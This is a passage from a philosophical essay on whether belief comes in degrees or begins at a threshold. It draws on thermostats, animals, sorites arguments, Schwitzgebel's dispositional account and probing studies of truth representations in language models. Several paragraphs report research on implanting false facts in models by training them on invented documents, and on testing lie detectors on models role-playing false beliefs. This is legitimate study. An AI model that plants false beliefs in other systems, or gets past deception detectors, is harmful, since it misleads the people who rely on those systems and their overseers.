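A thought experiment from Hattiangadi and Schoubye raises a possible objection to this reply. They imagine a community whose texts look exactly like English ones but mean something wildly different. Training on those texts would plausibly produce exactly the same model. States inside a model trained on English could still be about what English words are about, because what a state is about can depend partly on its surroundings, as it did for Dennett's enriched thermostat and the identical house next door.

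Their own account of implicit belief also leaves room for research. They say that implicit beliefs consist of inner units that correspond to certain things and vary systematically with their properties. They doubt that models have such units, partly because "bat" gets the same numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. The numbers are the same only at the start, because each layer of the network adds information from earlier words, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain. In "The cricketer dropped his bat", the numbers for "bat" can therefore change to reflect the word "cricketer".

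### Probes and interventions

Researchers can record all these numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 4,096 of them for each token at each of its 32 layers. To look for a belief-like state, researchers give the model many true and false statements, record the numbers at the end of each one, and train a probe on them. A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that receives the numbers but not the statement. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Training sets the weights so that true statements get high totals and false ones low totals. The weights define what researchers call a truth direction. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

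In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes create the pattern they find by replacing Llama 3.1 8B's trained settings with random ones. They measured how often each probe scored a true statement above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Four kinds of probe got between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random network and 1.0 on the trained one. The pattern therefore came from the model's training.

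Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activity and see whether the answers change. Ravfogel and colleagues had a version of Llama 3 complete sentences about which language someone speaks. The correct word was about four and a half times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. They then subtracted the model's average activity for false statements from its average for true ones, and added three times the result to the activity at one layer. The correct word tended to become more likely, even after false sentences. So the difference in activity between true and false statements also affects what the model writes.

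### Four conditions for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an inner state should meet before we call it belief-like. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Condition | What it requires | How a state could meet it partly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | It is right about most capital cities but few rivers |
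| Coherence | The state treats a statement and its denial as opposites, and works for combined statements and rewordings | It copes with "not" but not with "or" |
| Uniformity | The same state marks truth whatever the subject | It works for cities and animals but not for sums |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to produce its text | Changing it alters some answers that it should affect but not others |

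All four conditions come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that the more fully a state meets them, the more helpful it is to regard it as belief-like. As with Bennett's unity condition, though, a state can fail one of the four completely. A state that has no effect on anything the model writes fails the condition of use, however accurate it is.

No single condition is enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were over 80 per cent accurate on simple facts, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that accuracy fell to 40–60 per cent when they added sentences containing "not". On almost any list of settled facts, other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to check online or being believed by most Westerners. A similar difficulty arises with the frog, whose signal could be about flies or about small, dark, moving things.

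Uniformity is an awkward measure of belief for a gradualist. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic condition because it makes a model's beliefs easier for us to find. They expect that states which look scattered when researchers use today's probes may look uniform with better methods. But a model can't come to believe something more fully just because researchers' tools improve. A gradualist who thinks belief doesn't depend on the observer should therefore treat high uniformity as evidence of belief, not as part of what belief is.

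### How a representation of truth forms

Ravfogel and colleagues also watched a truth direction emerge. They trained a single-layer network on made-up facts about 512 subjects, each with one correct attribute. Every example contained two subjects, each paired with an attribute. Both attributes were correct in 99 per cent of the examples, and both were random in the rest.

Within 1,000 batches of examples, the network had memorised the facts and was completing over 99 per cent of the true examples correctly. Probes could tell a true first statement from a false one only after about 7,500 batches, and this change was abrupt. At roughly the same time, a false first statement began to lower the network's confidence in the correct answer to the second. Because the network's predictions changed along with the probes' scores, the change was very probably in the network and not only in the measure.

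The researchers also explained how the network did it. It had learned to represent each subject and its correct attribute by numbers that nearly cancelled out, so the total was smaller for true statements than for false ones. A later step that rescales the activity turned this difference into one that a probe could detect. A defender of a threshold might say that the network began to have something like beliefs at this point in training, because until then it had only stored associations.

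The same researchers then examined Pythia 6.9B, a language model whose makers saved copies throughout its training. They gave each copy four factual statements, with the earlier ones either all true or all false. They recorded how often the copy completed the last statement correctly, and how accurately a probe could classify the earlier ones as true or false.

| Training step | Last statement completed correctly | Probe score |
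|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Here the representation of truth formed gradually, starting long before the model had finished memorising facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because a real model is trained on new facts throughout, while the small network was trained on the same ones repeatedly. If so, the slow rise in the probe's score might consist of many small, abrupt changes at different times, but we can't tell from the score alone.

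### Changes in the model and changes in the measure

A smooth improvement can look abrupt if we measure it in the wrong way. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right rises from 50 to 70, 90 and then 99 per cent. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 0.1 to 3, 35 and then 90 per cent. If we counted only wholly correct answers, the ability would seem to appear almost from nowhere. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), some researchers think that the sudden abilities of larger models are a "mirage" of this kind. But not every jump comes from the measure, since the review also describes previous work in which a sudden improvement in models' use of earlier text coincided with the formation of a particular circuit.

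A cut-off can also make gradual differences look like steps when researchers compare models of different ability. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on denials, such as "Paris is not in France". They counted any score above 0.5 as a success, so a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 would turn a failure into a success. By this measure, the probes carried over on none of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions.

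The result may also depend on which layer is probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on other plain statements. Yet up to about layer 10 it sorted denials almost perfectly backwards, as if the activity showed only that Paris goes with France, whether or not the sentence contained "not". By the middle layers, the probe sorted both kinds correctly. The pattern that reverses for denials was nearly four times as strong at layer 7 as the pattern that holds for both kinds, and the two were about equal at layer 12. Bao and colleagues took their readings from the 8B models at or next to layer 12, so some of the failures they counted may be cases where a representation of truth was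 still forming as the model processed the sentence.

Other measures can suggest that a representation is fading when it isn't. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports on a network trained to solve digit puzzles, whose inner activity represented the state of the puzzle. As the network worked through a puzzle, the accuracy of the probes fell towards zero, but they still gave every correct description a higher total than every incorrect one. Accuracy fell because the totals had shifted while the dividing line between "yes" and "no" had stayed where it was.

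A measure can also stop rising while the model continues to change. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, examined 37 copies of a small language model, OLMo 2 1B, from early in its training. By step 4,000, a probe could separate sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" with about 95 per cent accuracy, which then hardly changed for over 30,000 steps. This ability depends on single words and appeared sharply, by about step 1,000. A harder ability, telling lying to protect a brother from lying to humiliate him, depends on the rest of the sentence because the verb is the same. It appeared more gradually, at about step 5,000.

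Reblitz-Richardson measured how much random noise it took to make the probe fail, to see what happened after the probe's accuracy levelled off. The amount seemed to keep changing, and later layers seemed far more robust than earlier ones, but much of the apparent change disappeared after a correction for the larger numbers in later layers, which the same noise disturbs less.

Gradual change inside a network can also precede a sudden improvement in its performance. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes small networks that learned tasks such as adding up the numbers in a moving window. Their errors stayed high for a long time and then fell suddenly, but the part of the network that picks out the right numbers had already been improving steadily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes such jumps to a general method that can develop slowly alongside memorised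 answers, with little effect on performance until it becomes the stronger of the two.

These findings show that we need to decide what belief is before we can use a model's learning curves to tell whether belief arises gradually or at a threshold. If belief is good performance, it may begin suddenly, but if it is an inner state of the right kind, the same network may have acquired it slowly.

### What an inner state does to the case for belief

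Malcolm thought that a complete physical explanation of behaviour would leave nothing for beliefs to explain. Research on truth directions suggests that explaining a mechanism can instead support attributing beliefs. If researchers find a state that matches the truth on many subjects, and show that changing it changes the model's answers in the expected way, they have explained part of the mechanism and given us a better reason to say that the model takes some things to be true. If they had found something like Block's lookup table instead, that would have counted against saying so.

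A set of separate rules of thumb would fall between these cases. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on seven sets of questions yielded truth directions with almost nothing in common, and that a probe trained on one kind of task often failed on another. Bao and colleagues, by contrast, found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on answers to quiz questions.

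Poulis and colleagues help explain the difference. Their probes worked well when the model only had to recall facts, but much less well when it had to calculate or count, as in judging whether exactly two of five cities are in Germany. A model may therefore have one fairly general way of marking facts it recalls, and less regular ways of marking results it has to work out. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of belief. There would be much less reason to say it had beliefs if its rules tracked only which words usually go together, like the early layers that ignored "not".

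It may also be unclear whose view a probe detects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 of their answers. Many of the eight probes they tested did not reliably flag the falsehoods. A probe that follows the character's opinions could be evidence that the character, not the model, has the beliefs, or it could simply be a bad probe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested several methods on models with up to a trillion parameters, or adjustable settings, and concluded that none can yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

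Researchers have more control when they implant the belief themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Their most successful method was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents written as if the false fact were true. They then tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and showed internal activity similar to its activity for real knowledge.

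The results depended on how plausible the fact was. A model trained to think that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit kept to this even after considering the usual advice to bake them at 350. In a stricter test on a smaller model, no probe could distinguish the most plausible false facts from real knowledge. Models held much less firmly to false facts that contradict basic science. A model trained to think that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could say it was false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it.

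This is the best evidence so far that a model's state can have some features of belief and lack others. But the model may have stored both views, as with the models trained to play historical characters.

Counting how often a model acts on a false fact gives a smoother but harder-to-interpret result. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to treat any statement in a special part of its instructions as prior knowledge. They then tested it on false statements that had not been in its training. Before training, 9 per cent of its answers relied on the false statement without mentioning the instructions. This share rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

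These percentages might show a belief growing stronger, or a complete belief appearing in more of the answers. Sutradhar and Roger therefore also looked inside the model. When the original model processed a false statement, its activity pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong", even if it didn't write them. The trained model's activity pointed towards these words no more for the false statement than for true ones. This makes it less likely that the trained model was only affirming the statement while still representing it as false.

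Both experiments started with models that already had a lot of knowledge, or something very like it. Such a model may half believe a particular thing, as a person with Capgras delusion may. To find a system halfway to having any beliefs at all, researchers would have to look much earlier in training, when a model completes hardly any facts correctly and a probe's score is close to chance.

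## What the cases have in common and where they differ

To say that a half-trained network is halfway to having beliefs, we need a scale to put it on. Philosophers have used the cases from the thermostat to the language model to argue for six conditions, and each could supply such a scale:

- **Error:** the system's states can be mistaken, and not only by the standards of its users.
- **Flexible use:** the same state can guide different actions, depending on what else the system wants or is asked to do.
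- **Many routes:** the system can reach one goal by movements that have nothing else in common, as Bennett requires.
- **Language:** the system can keep up its side of a conversation, whether or not it understands the words.
- **Inner structure:** the system stores information in separate parts that it can recombine.
- **Consciousness:** there is something it is like to be the system.

The answers in the table are based on the behaviour that philosophers discuss in each case. "Yes?" and "No?" mark the better supported answer to a disputed question, and "?" means neither answer is clearly better supported.

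| Case | Error | Flexible use | Many routes | Language | Inner structure | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Magnetic bacterium | ? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Frog | Yes? | No | No | No | No? | ? |
| Digger wasp | Yes? | No? | Partly | No | ? | ? |
| Dog | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Yes? |
| Man on the ladder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes |
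| Block's machine | ? | No | ? | Yes | No | No? |
| Chinese room | ? | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes? | No? |
| Strong language model | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes | ? | ? |

Even the man has one disputed entry, because human memory may not store beliefs separately.

The cases don't form a single line from less to more, because neither the dog nor the language model meets every condition that the other meets. Each has four favourable entries, including the disputed ones, but only the dog's include consciousness and only the model's include language. Which of them ranks higher therefore depends on which of those two conditions is given more weight. Davidson treats language as essential and so denies that the dog has beliefs, while Searle, who ties belief to consciousness, grants the dog beliefs and denies them to the computer.

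This counts against the single progression in *True Believers*, where Dennett goes from thermostats to household robots and adds, "Finally you reach us." But it doesn't refute gradualism. The dog and the model may both be closer to belief than the thermostat even if neither is closer than the other, just as two cities can both be bigger than a village even if one has more people and the other covers more land.

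Among living things, several of the conditions tend to develop together. Sims suggests a reason, drawing on the philosopher Kim Sterelny. In a simple environment, each cue reliably indicates one resource, so a fixed response is enough. Where predators hide and prey deceives, one cue can indicate several things, and several cues can indicate the same thing. An animal there does better if it can combine cues and choose among actions. Sims adds that these abilities aren't always an advantage, since a complicated creature may respond too slowly in a simple environment. Machines don't share this history, so an engineer can give a machine fluent conversation without giving it any of the other conditions.

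The conditions also depend on each other. Bennett imagines an animal that usually catches flies but sometimes snaps up a fly-sized piece of bark. We could say that it mistakes the bark for a fly, or that it correctly takes both to be small and dark. Bennett decides between these by looking at what else the animal does. If it has other ways of catching flies but passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it is probably after flies and took the bark by mistake. So we have better grounds for attributing error to an animal that has many routes to a goal.

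For the same reason, Bennett thinks Dennett's drinks machine is a poor example of error. The machine has no goal by which to judge its mistakes. It does nothing to get people to put coins in, so taking coins isn't its goal. If its goal were to get rid of drinks, a metal slug would serve as well as a quarter. A thermostat at least acts as it does because doing so tends to bring about a certain result.

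### One small addition at a time

Dennett's enriched thermostat suggests a general argument for gradualism:

1. A long series of small additions leads from a thermostat to a person.
2. No single small addition turns a system without beliefs into a system with beliefs.
3. The person at the end of the series has beliefs.
4. Therefore the thermostat has beliefs too, though perhaps only slight ones.

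If the thermostat had no beliefs, then by premise 2 the next system would have none either, and so on up to the person. Premises 1 and 2 therefore imply only that if the person has beliefs, so does the thermostat. Someone who is sure that thermostats have no beliefs can use the same premises to conclude that people have none. We could also extend the series down from the thermostat to a lump of metal, and the argument would then imply that the metal has beliefs.

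Philosophers call an argument like this a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. The ancient version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), starts with one grain of wheat, which is not a heap. If adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, then a million grains are not a heap either. The argument requires a series in which neighbouring cases differ only slightly in whatever decides whether the word applies.

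If a system can meet some of the six conditions without the others, belief has no single dimension of this kind. An engineer could give the thermostat the ability to converse first and flexible use later, or the other way round, and the systems in the middle of one series might not appear in the other. A defender of a sharp threshold will reject premise 2. If consciousness has no borderline cases and belief requires it, one of the additions makes the difference between a system without beliefs and one with them, however small it looks to the engineer.

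### The argument that there were never any mammals

Dennett compares arguments like these with an argument about mammals. Pollack (2006), in *Rings and Bridges*, quotes it from Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
2. There have been only finitely many mammals.
3. If there had ever been a mammal, then by premise 1 there would have been infinitely many.
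4. Therefore there have never been any mammals.

Step 3 follows because no animal is its own ancestor, so the line of mothers can't loop. If every mammal in the line has a mammal for a mother, the line never ends.

The conclusion is absurd, so premise 1 must be at fault, yet nobody can point to a mammal whose mother was clearly not a mammal. Sanford (1975), in *Infinity and vagueness*, explains that when a word is vague, a claim about every member of a series can fail to be true without a clear counterexample, and a finite series may have no definite first member. He also considers whether there could have been finitely many hours so far but no first hour.

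The faulty premise is easy to assert by accident. The biologist Richard Dawkins, writing in the online magazine Edge, says that every child ever born belonged to the same species as its mother. If that were strictly true, no lineage could ever have changed species. But Dawkins also says that some individuals must have been exactly intermediate between two species, which suggests the safer claim that no child clearly belonged to a different species from its mother.

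The mammal argument shows that a real difference doesn't need a sharp line. As Zimmerman (2020) points out, all mammals resemble one another in certain respects, so when we call something a mammal, we say something about what it is objectively like. The same may be true of believers. Pollack uses the mammals to give a good answer to people who argue that evolution or engineering could never produce meaning from meaningless parts, because no single step could do it.

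The parallel with mammals doesn't support the claim that a thermostat has slight beliefs. Mammals descend from fish through many small steps, yet a fish isn't even slightly a mammal. Someone who thinks that belief begins somewhere between the wasp and the dog, with no sharp line, can cite the example of mammals just as well as Dennett can.

### Three accounts of the middle

Suppose there are ten kinds of animal, numbered from 0 to 9. Each animal's number is the number of purposes for which it can use its memory of where some food is, such as eating the food, carrying it to its young or leading a companion to it. If we agree that animal 0 has no belief about where the food is and that animal 9 has one, what should we say about the animals in between?

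One answer is that there is no fact of the matter for some of them. According to supervaluationism, a vague word like "belief" could be made precise in several reasonable ways, and a statement is true if it is true on all of them. If the reasonable definitions set the minimum at three, four, five or six purposes, then animals 6 to 9 have beliefs about the food on every definition, and animals 0 to 2 have them on none. Animals 3, 4 and 5 are borderline cases because they have beliefs about the food on some definitions but not on others.

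On this theory, premise 2 of the argument for gradualism is false. Every definition draws a line between some animal and the next, so it is true that one extra purpose makes the difference somewhere. But there is no particular place where it does so, because the definitions draw the line in different places. Many people find it odd that "there is a first believer" could be true when no animal is definitely the first. The list of reasonable definitions may also be vague, since it isn't obvious that a definition requiring seven purposes would be unreasonable.

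A second answer is that there is a sharp line but nobody can find it. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, thinks that the way people use a word fixes exactly where it applies, though too many facts about usage are relevant for anyone to know them all. He adds that we can know a vague word applies to something only if it also applies to things that differ very slightly from it, since otherwise we would be right only by luck. If the line falls between animals 3 and 4, animal 4 has a belief about the food, but we can't know that it does, because animal 3 is so similar and has none.

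Baumgaertner also argues that our failure to find sharp boundaries doesn't show that there are none. That is fair, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accepting such a boundary would mean accepting that we can't know where it is, what pattern of usage fixes it, or by what rule the usage does so.

Even if Williamson is right, his line would be little help to a defender of a sharp threshold, because its position depends on how speakers use the word "belief". If they had used it slightly differently, the line might have fallen between animals 4 and 5, though the animals would have been exactly the same. Someone who thinks belief begins when consciousness switches on has in mind a large change in the creature itself.

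Dennett would side with the first answer. In a passage about species that Philosophy News quotes, he says there are "no secret facts" that could settle where one ends and another begins. He uses the word "sorta" for the cases in between. *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012) proposes that simple systems have "sorta beliefs", just as there were "sorta mammals" before there were mammals. A computer's processor sorta understands addition, because it reliably adds when a program instructs it to. A chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. Engineers can treat each part as if it understood its job, use it to build something cleverer, and repeat this until they have a system that deserves to be called comprehending.

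The word "sorta" seems to cover two different things here. Dennett says he sorta understands "E=mc²", meaning he partly grasps something a physicist grasps better. The processor adds perfectly, but adding is one narrow job, and the processor lacks the rest of what understanding usually involves, perhaps entirely.

In the same essay, Dennett praises Alan Turing for showing how to break down the work of human calculators until "the last tiny smidgens of understanding" were gone. If the basic steps contain no understanding and the whole machine can have some, then understanding begins somewhere along the way, even if there is no sharp line. But if the basic steps still contain a little, Turing didn't remove it all. Dennett could reply that "sorta understanding" is only a label for work that is good enough to build on. The label would then be useful to engineers, but it would no longer be evidence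 that the simplest systems have a small amount of the understanding we have.

### People who partly fit the pattern of a belief

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2000) gives a fuller account of what it is to be in the middle, and compares having a belief to having a personality trait. A hot-tempered person tends to get angry over small things, stay angry after a fight, and be easily frustrated. To be hot-tempered is just to fit this pattern well enough. In the same way, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to look there when she wants a beer, say so when asked, feel surprised if the fridge is empty, and conclude that there is beer in the house.

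No single one of these tendencies is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of them someone has, and the more central they are to the pattern, the more accurate it is to say she has the belief. Schwitzgebel's example of a middle case is Joe, who knows his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a beer. He knows where to find a Budweiser, but he would presumably tell a thirsty guest that he had no beer.

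The more troubling cases are about people's attitudes to each other. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but often act as though they weren't. A manager like this might feel no doubt when she considers the question, and defend her answer with good evidence. Yet she is more impressed by an applicant of her own race than by an equally good applicant of another, and she is surprised when a colleague of another race solves a hard problem. She speaks, feels and argues like someone who believes in equality, but her expectations and judgments don't fit that belief. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't.

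The manager doesn't hesitate when asked, so she doesn't have a middling credence. She also differs from someone who conceals what she believes. Suppose a prejudiced boss had threatened to fire her if she hired anyone of another race. Her decisions would then be weak evidence of her beliefs, because she would still fit the pattern in every other situation. Schwitzgebel says we excuse departures from the pattern that are limited in this way. The manager's actual departures have no such excuse, and they occur in many kinds of situation.

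The manager affirms a belief without fully acting on it. A philosophical sceptic may do the opposite, claiming to believe nothing but still jumping out of the way of a runaway carriage. In a guest post on a blog about Chinese philosophy, Schwitzgebel accepts that this sceptic has at least part of the pattern of someone who believes that the carriage is coming.

According to Moore, Schwitzgebel calls his own account superficial because it identifies belief with the pattern itself. "Deep" accounts identify it with whatever produces the pattern. On a deep account, the manager might fully believe in equality but have habits or associations that often override that belief. Both accounts predict that she will say one thing and do another. To understand how she might change, we would ask on a deep account what is interfering with a belief she already has, whereas on Schwitzgebel's account she doesn't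 fully have it yet. He thinks many of our most morally important beliefs change only gradually and with effort, so she may come to believe in equality more fully as her reactions catch up with what she says.

The manager's case concerns a single belief, but Schwitzgebel's account can be extended to whole systems. A thermostat that turns on the heat in a cold room has one of the many tendencies that go with believing that the room is cold. Schwitzgebel says that the match with those tendencies has to be good enough, and that how good depends on the context. So even on his account, a poor match may amount to no belief at all, just as we wouldn't call someone slightly hot-tempered only because he is slow to calm down on the rare occasions when he gets angry.

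Partial fit is compatible with the first two answers about the ten animals. Someone who holds that the manager partly fits the pattern could also hold either that there is no fact about whether she believes in equality or that there is a fact but nobody can know it. Those answers are about whether a sentence with a vague word is true. Schwitzgebel's account describes what the person is like, which we can find out without settling how vague words work.

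### Blurred thresholds and sudden jumps

Most threshold views, including Davidson's, are compatible with a vague threshold. The exceptions are views that require an all-or-nothing condition, such as consciousness understood as having no borderline cases, or a structure that is either stored or not.

Gradualists can accept some sudden jumps. Someone who wins a lottery gets much richer overnight, but wealth still comes in degrees. Replying to a critic, Dennett (2018) says he wants to keep gradualism, which rules out "giant leaps", while marking a few "landmark differences" between kinds of minds. He contrasts this with Skinner's view that a single kind of learning, applied repeatedly, leads to human minds. A new way of learning could therefore make a big difference quickly. But a gradualist can't accept a sudden jump from no belief to some belief, because that would be a sharp first case.

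If both sides make these concessions, their views on intermediate cases may look almost the same. They would still disagree about whether a system that fails one condition entirely can make up for it by doing well on the others. Suppose we score systems from 0 to 1 for flexible use and for language. A gradualist who allows this might average the two scores. Someone who thinks belief requires both might multiply them, so that a zero on either gives a total of zero.

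| System | Flexible use | Language | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Child with a few words | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Child speaking in sentences | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Adult | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both totals rise smoothly as the child learns to talk. The two methods also agree about the adult, but they disagree most about the dog. The dog is almost as much of a believer as the child with a few words under the first method, and not a believer at all under the second. If we replaced language with consciousness, the same dispute would arise over a machine that was very flexible but had no conscious experience.

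More facts about the dog's flexibility won't settle whether to average or multiply its scores, because they would change only its score for flexible use. Buckner argues in *Transitional Gradation in the Mind* that where many slightly different forms connect two psychological kinds, it is arbitrary which similarities we use to define the kinds. If that is true of belief, then the choice between averaging and multiplying is also arbitrary, and they are just two ways of using the word "belief".

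Defenders of a threshold can reply that some classifications are more natural than others, even if their edges are blurred. They would need to show that their condition changes what the other abilities can do, so that even a very flexible creature without it would be doing something quite different from believing. Davidson tries to show this for language by arguing that only a speaker can grasp that a belief might be false. If he is right, a dog that scores zero for language also can't make the kind of error that belief requires. But this reason for multiplying the scores fails if the dog can find out, without being able to talk, that it is wrong about the cat.
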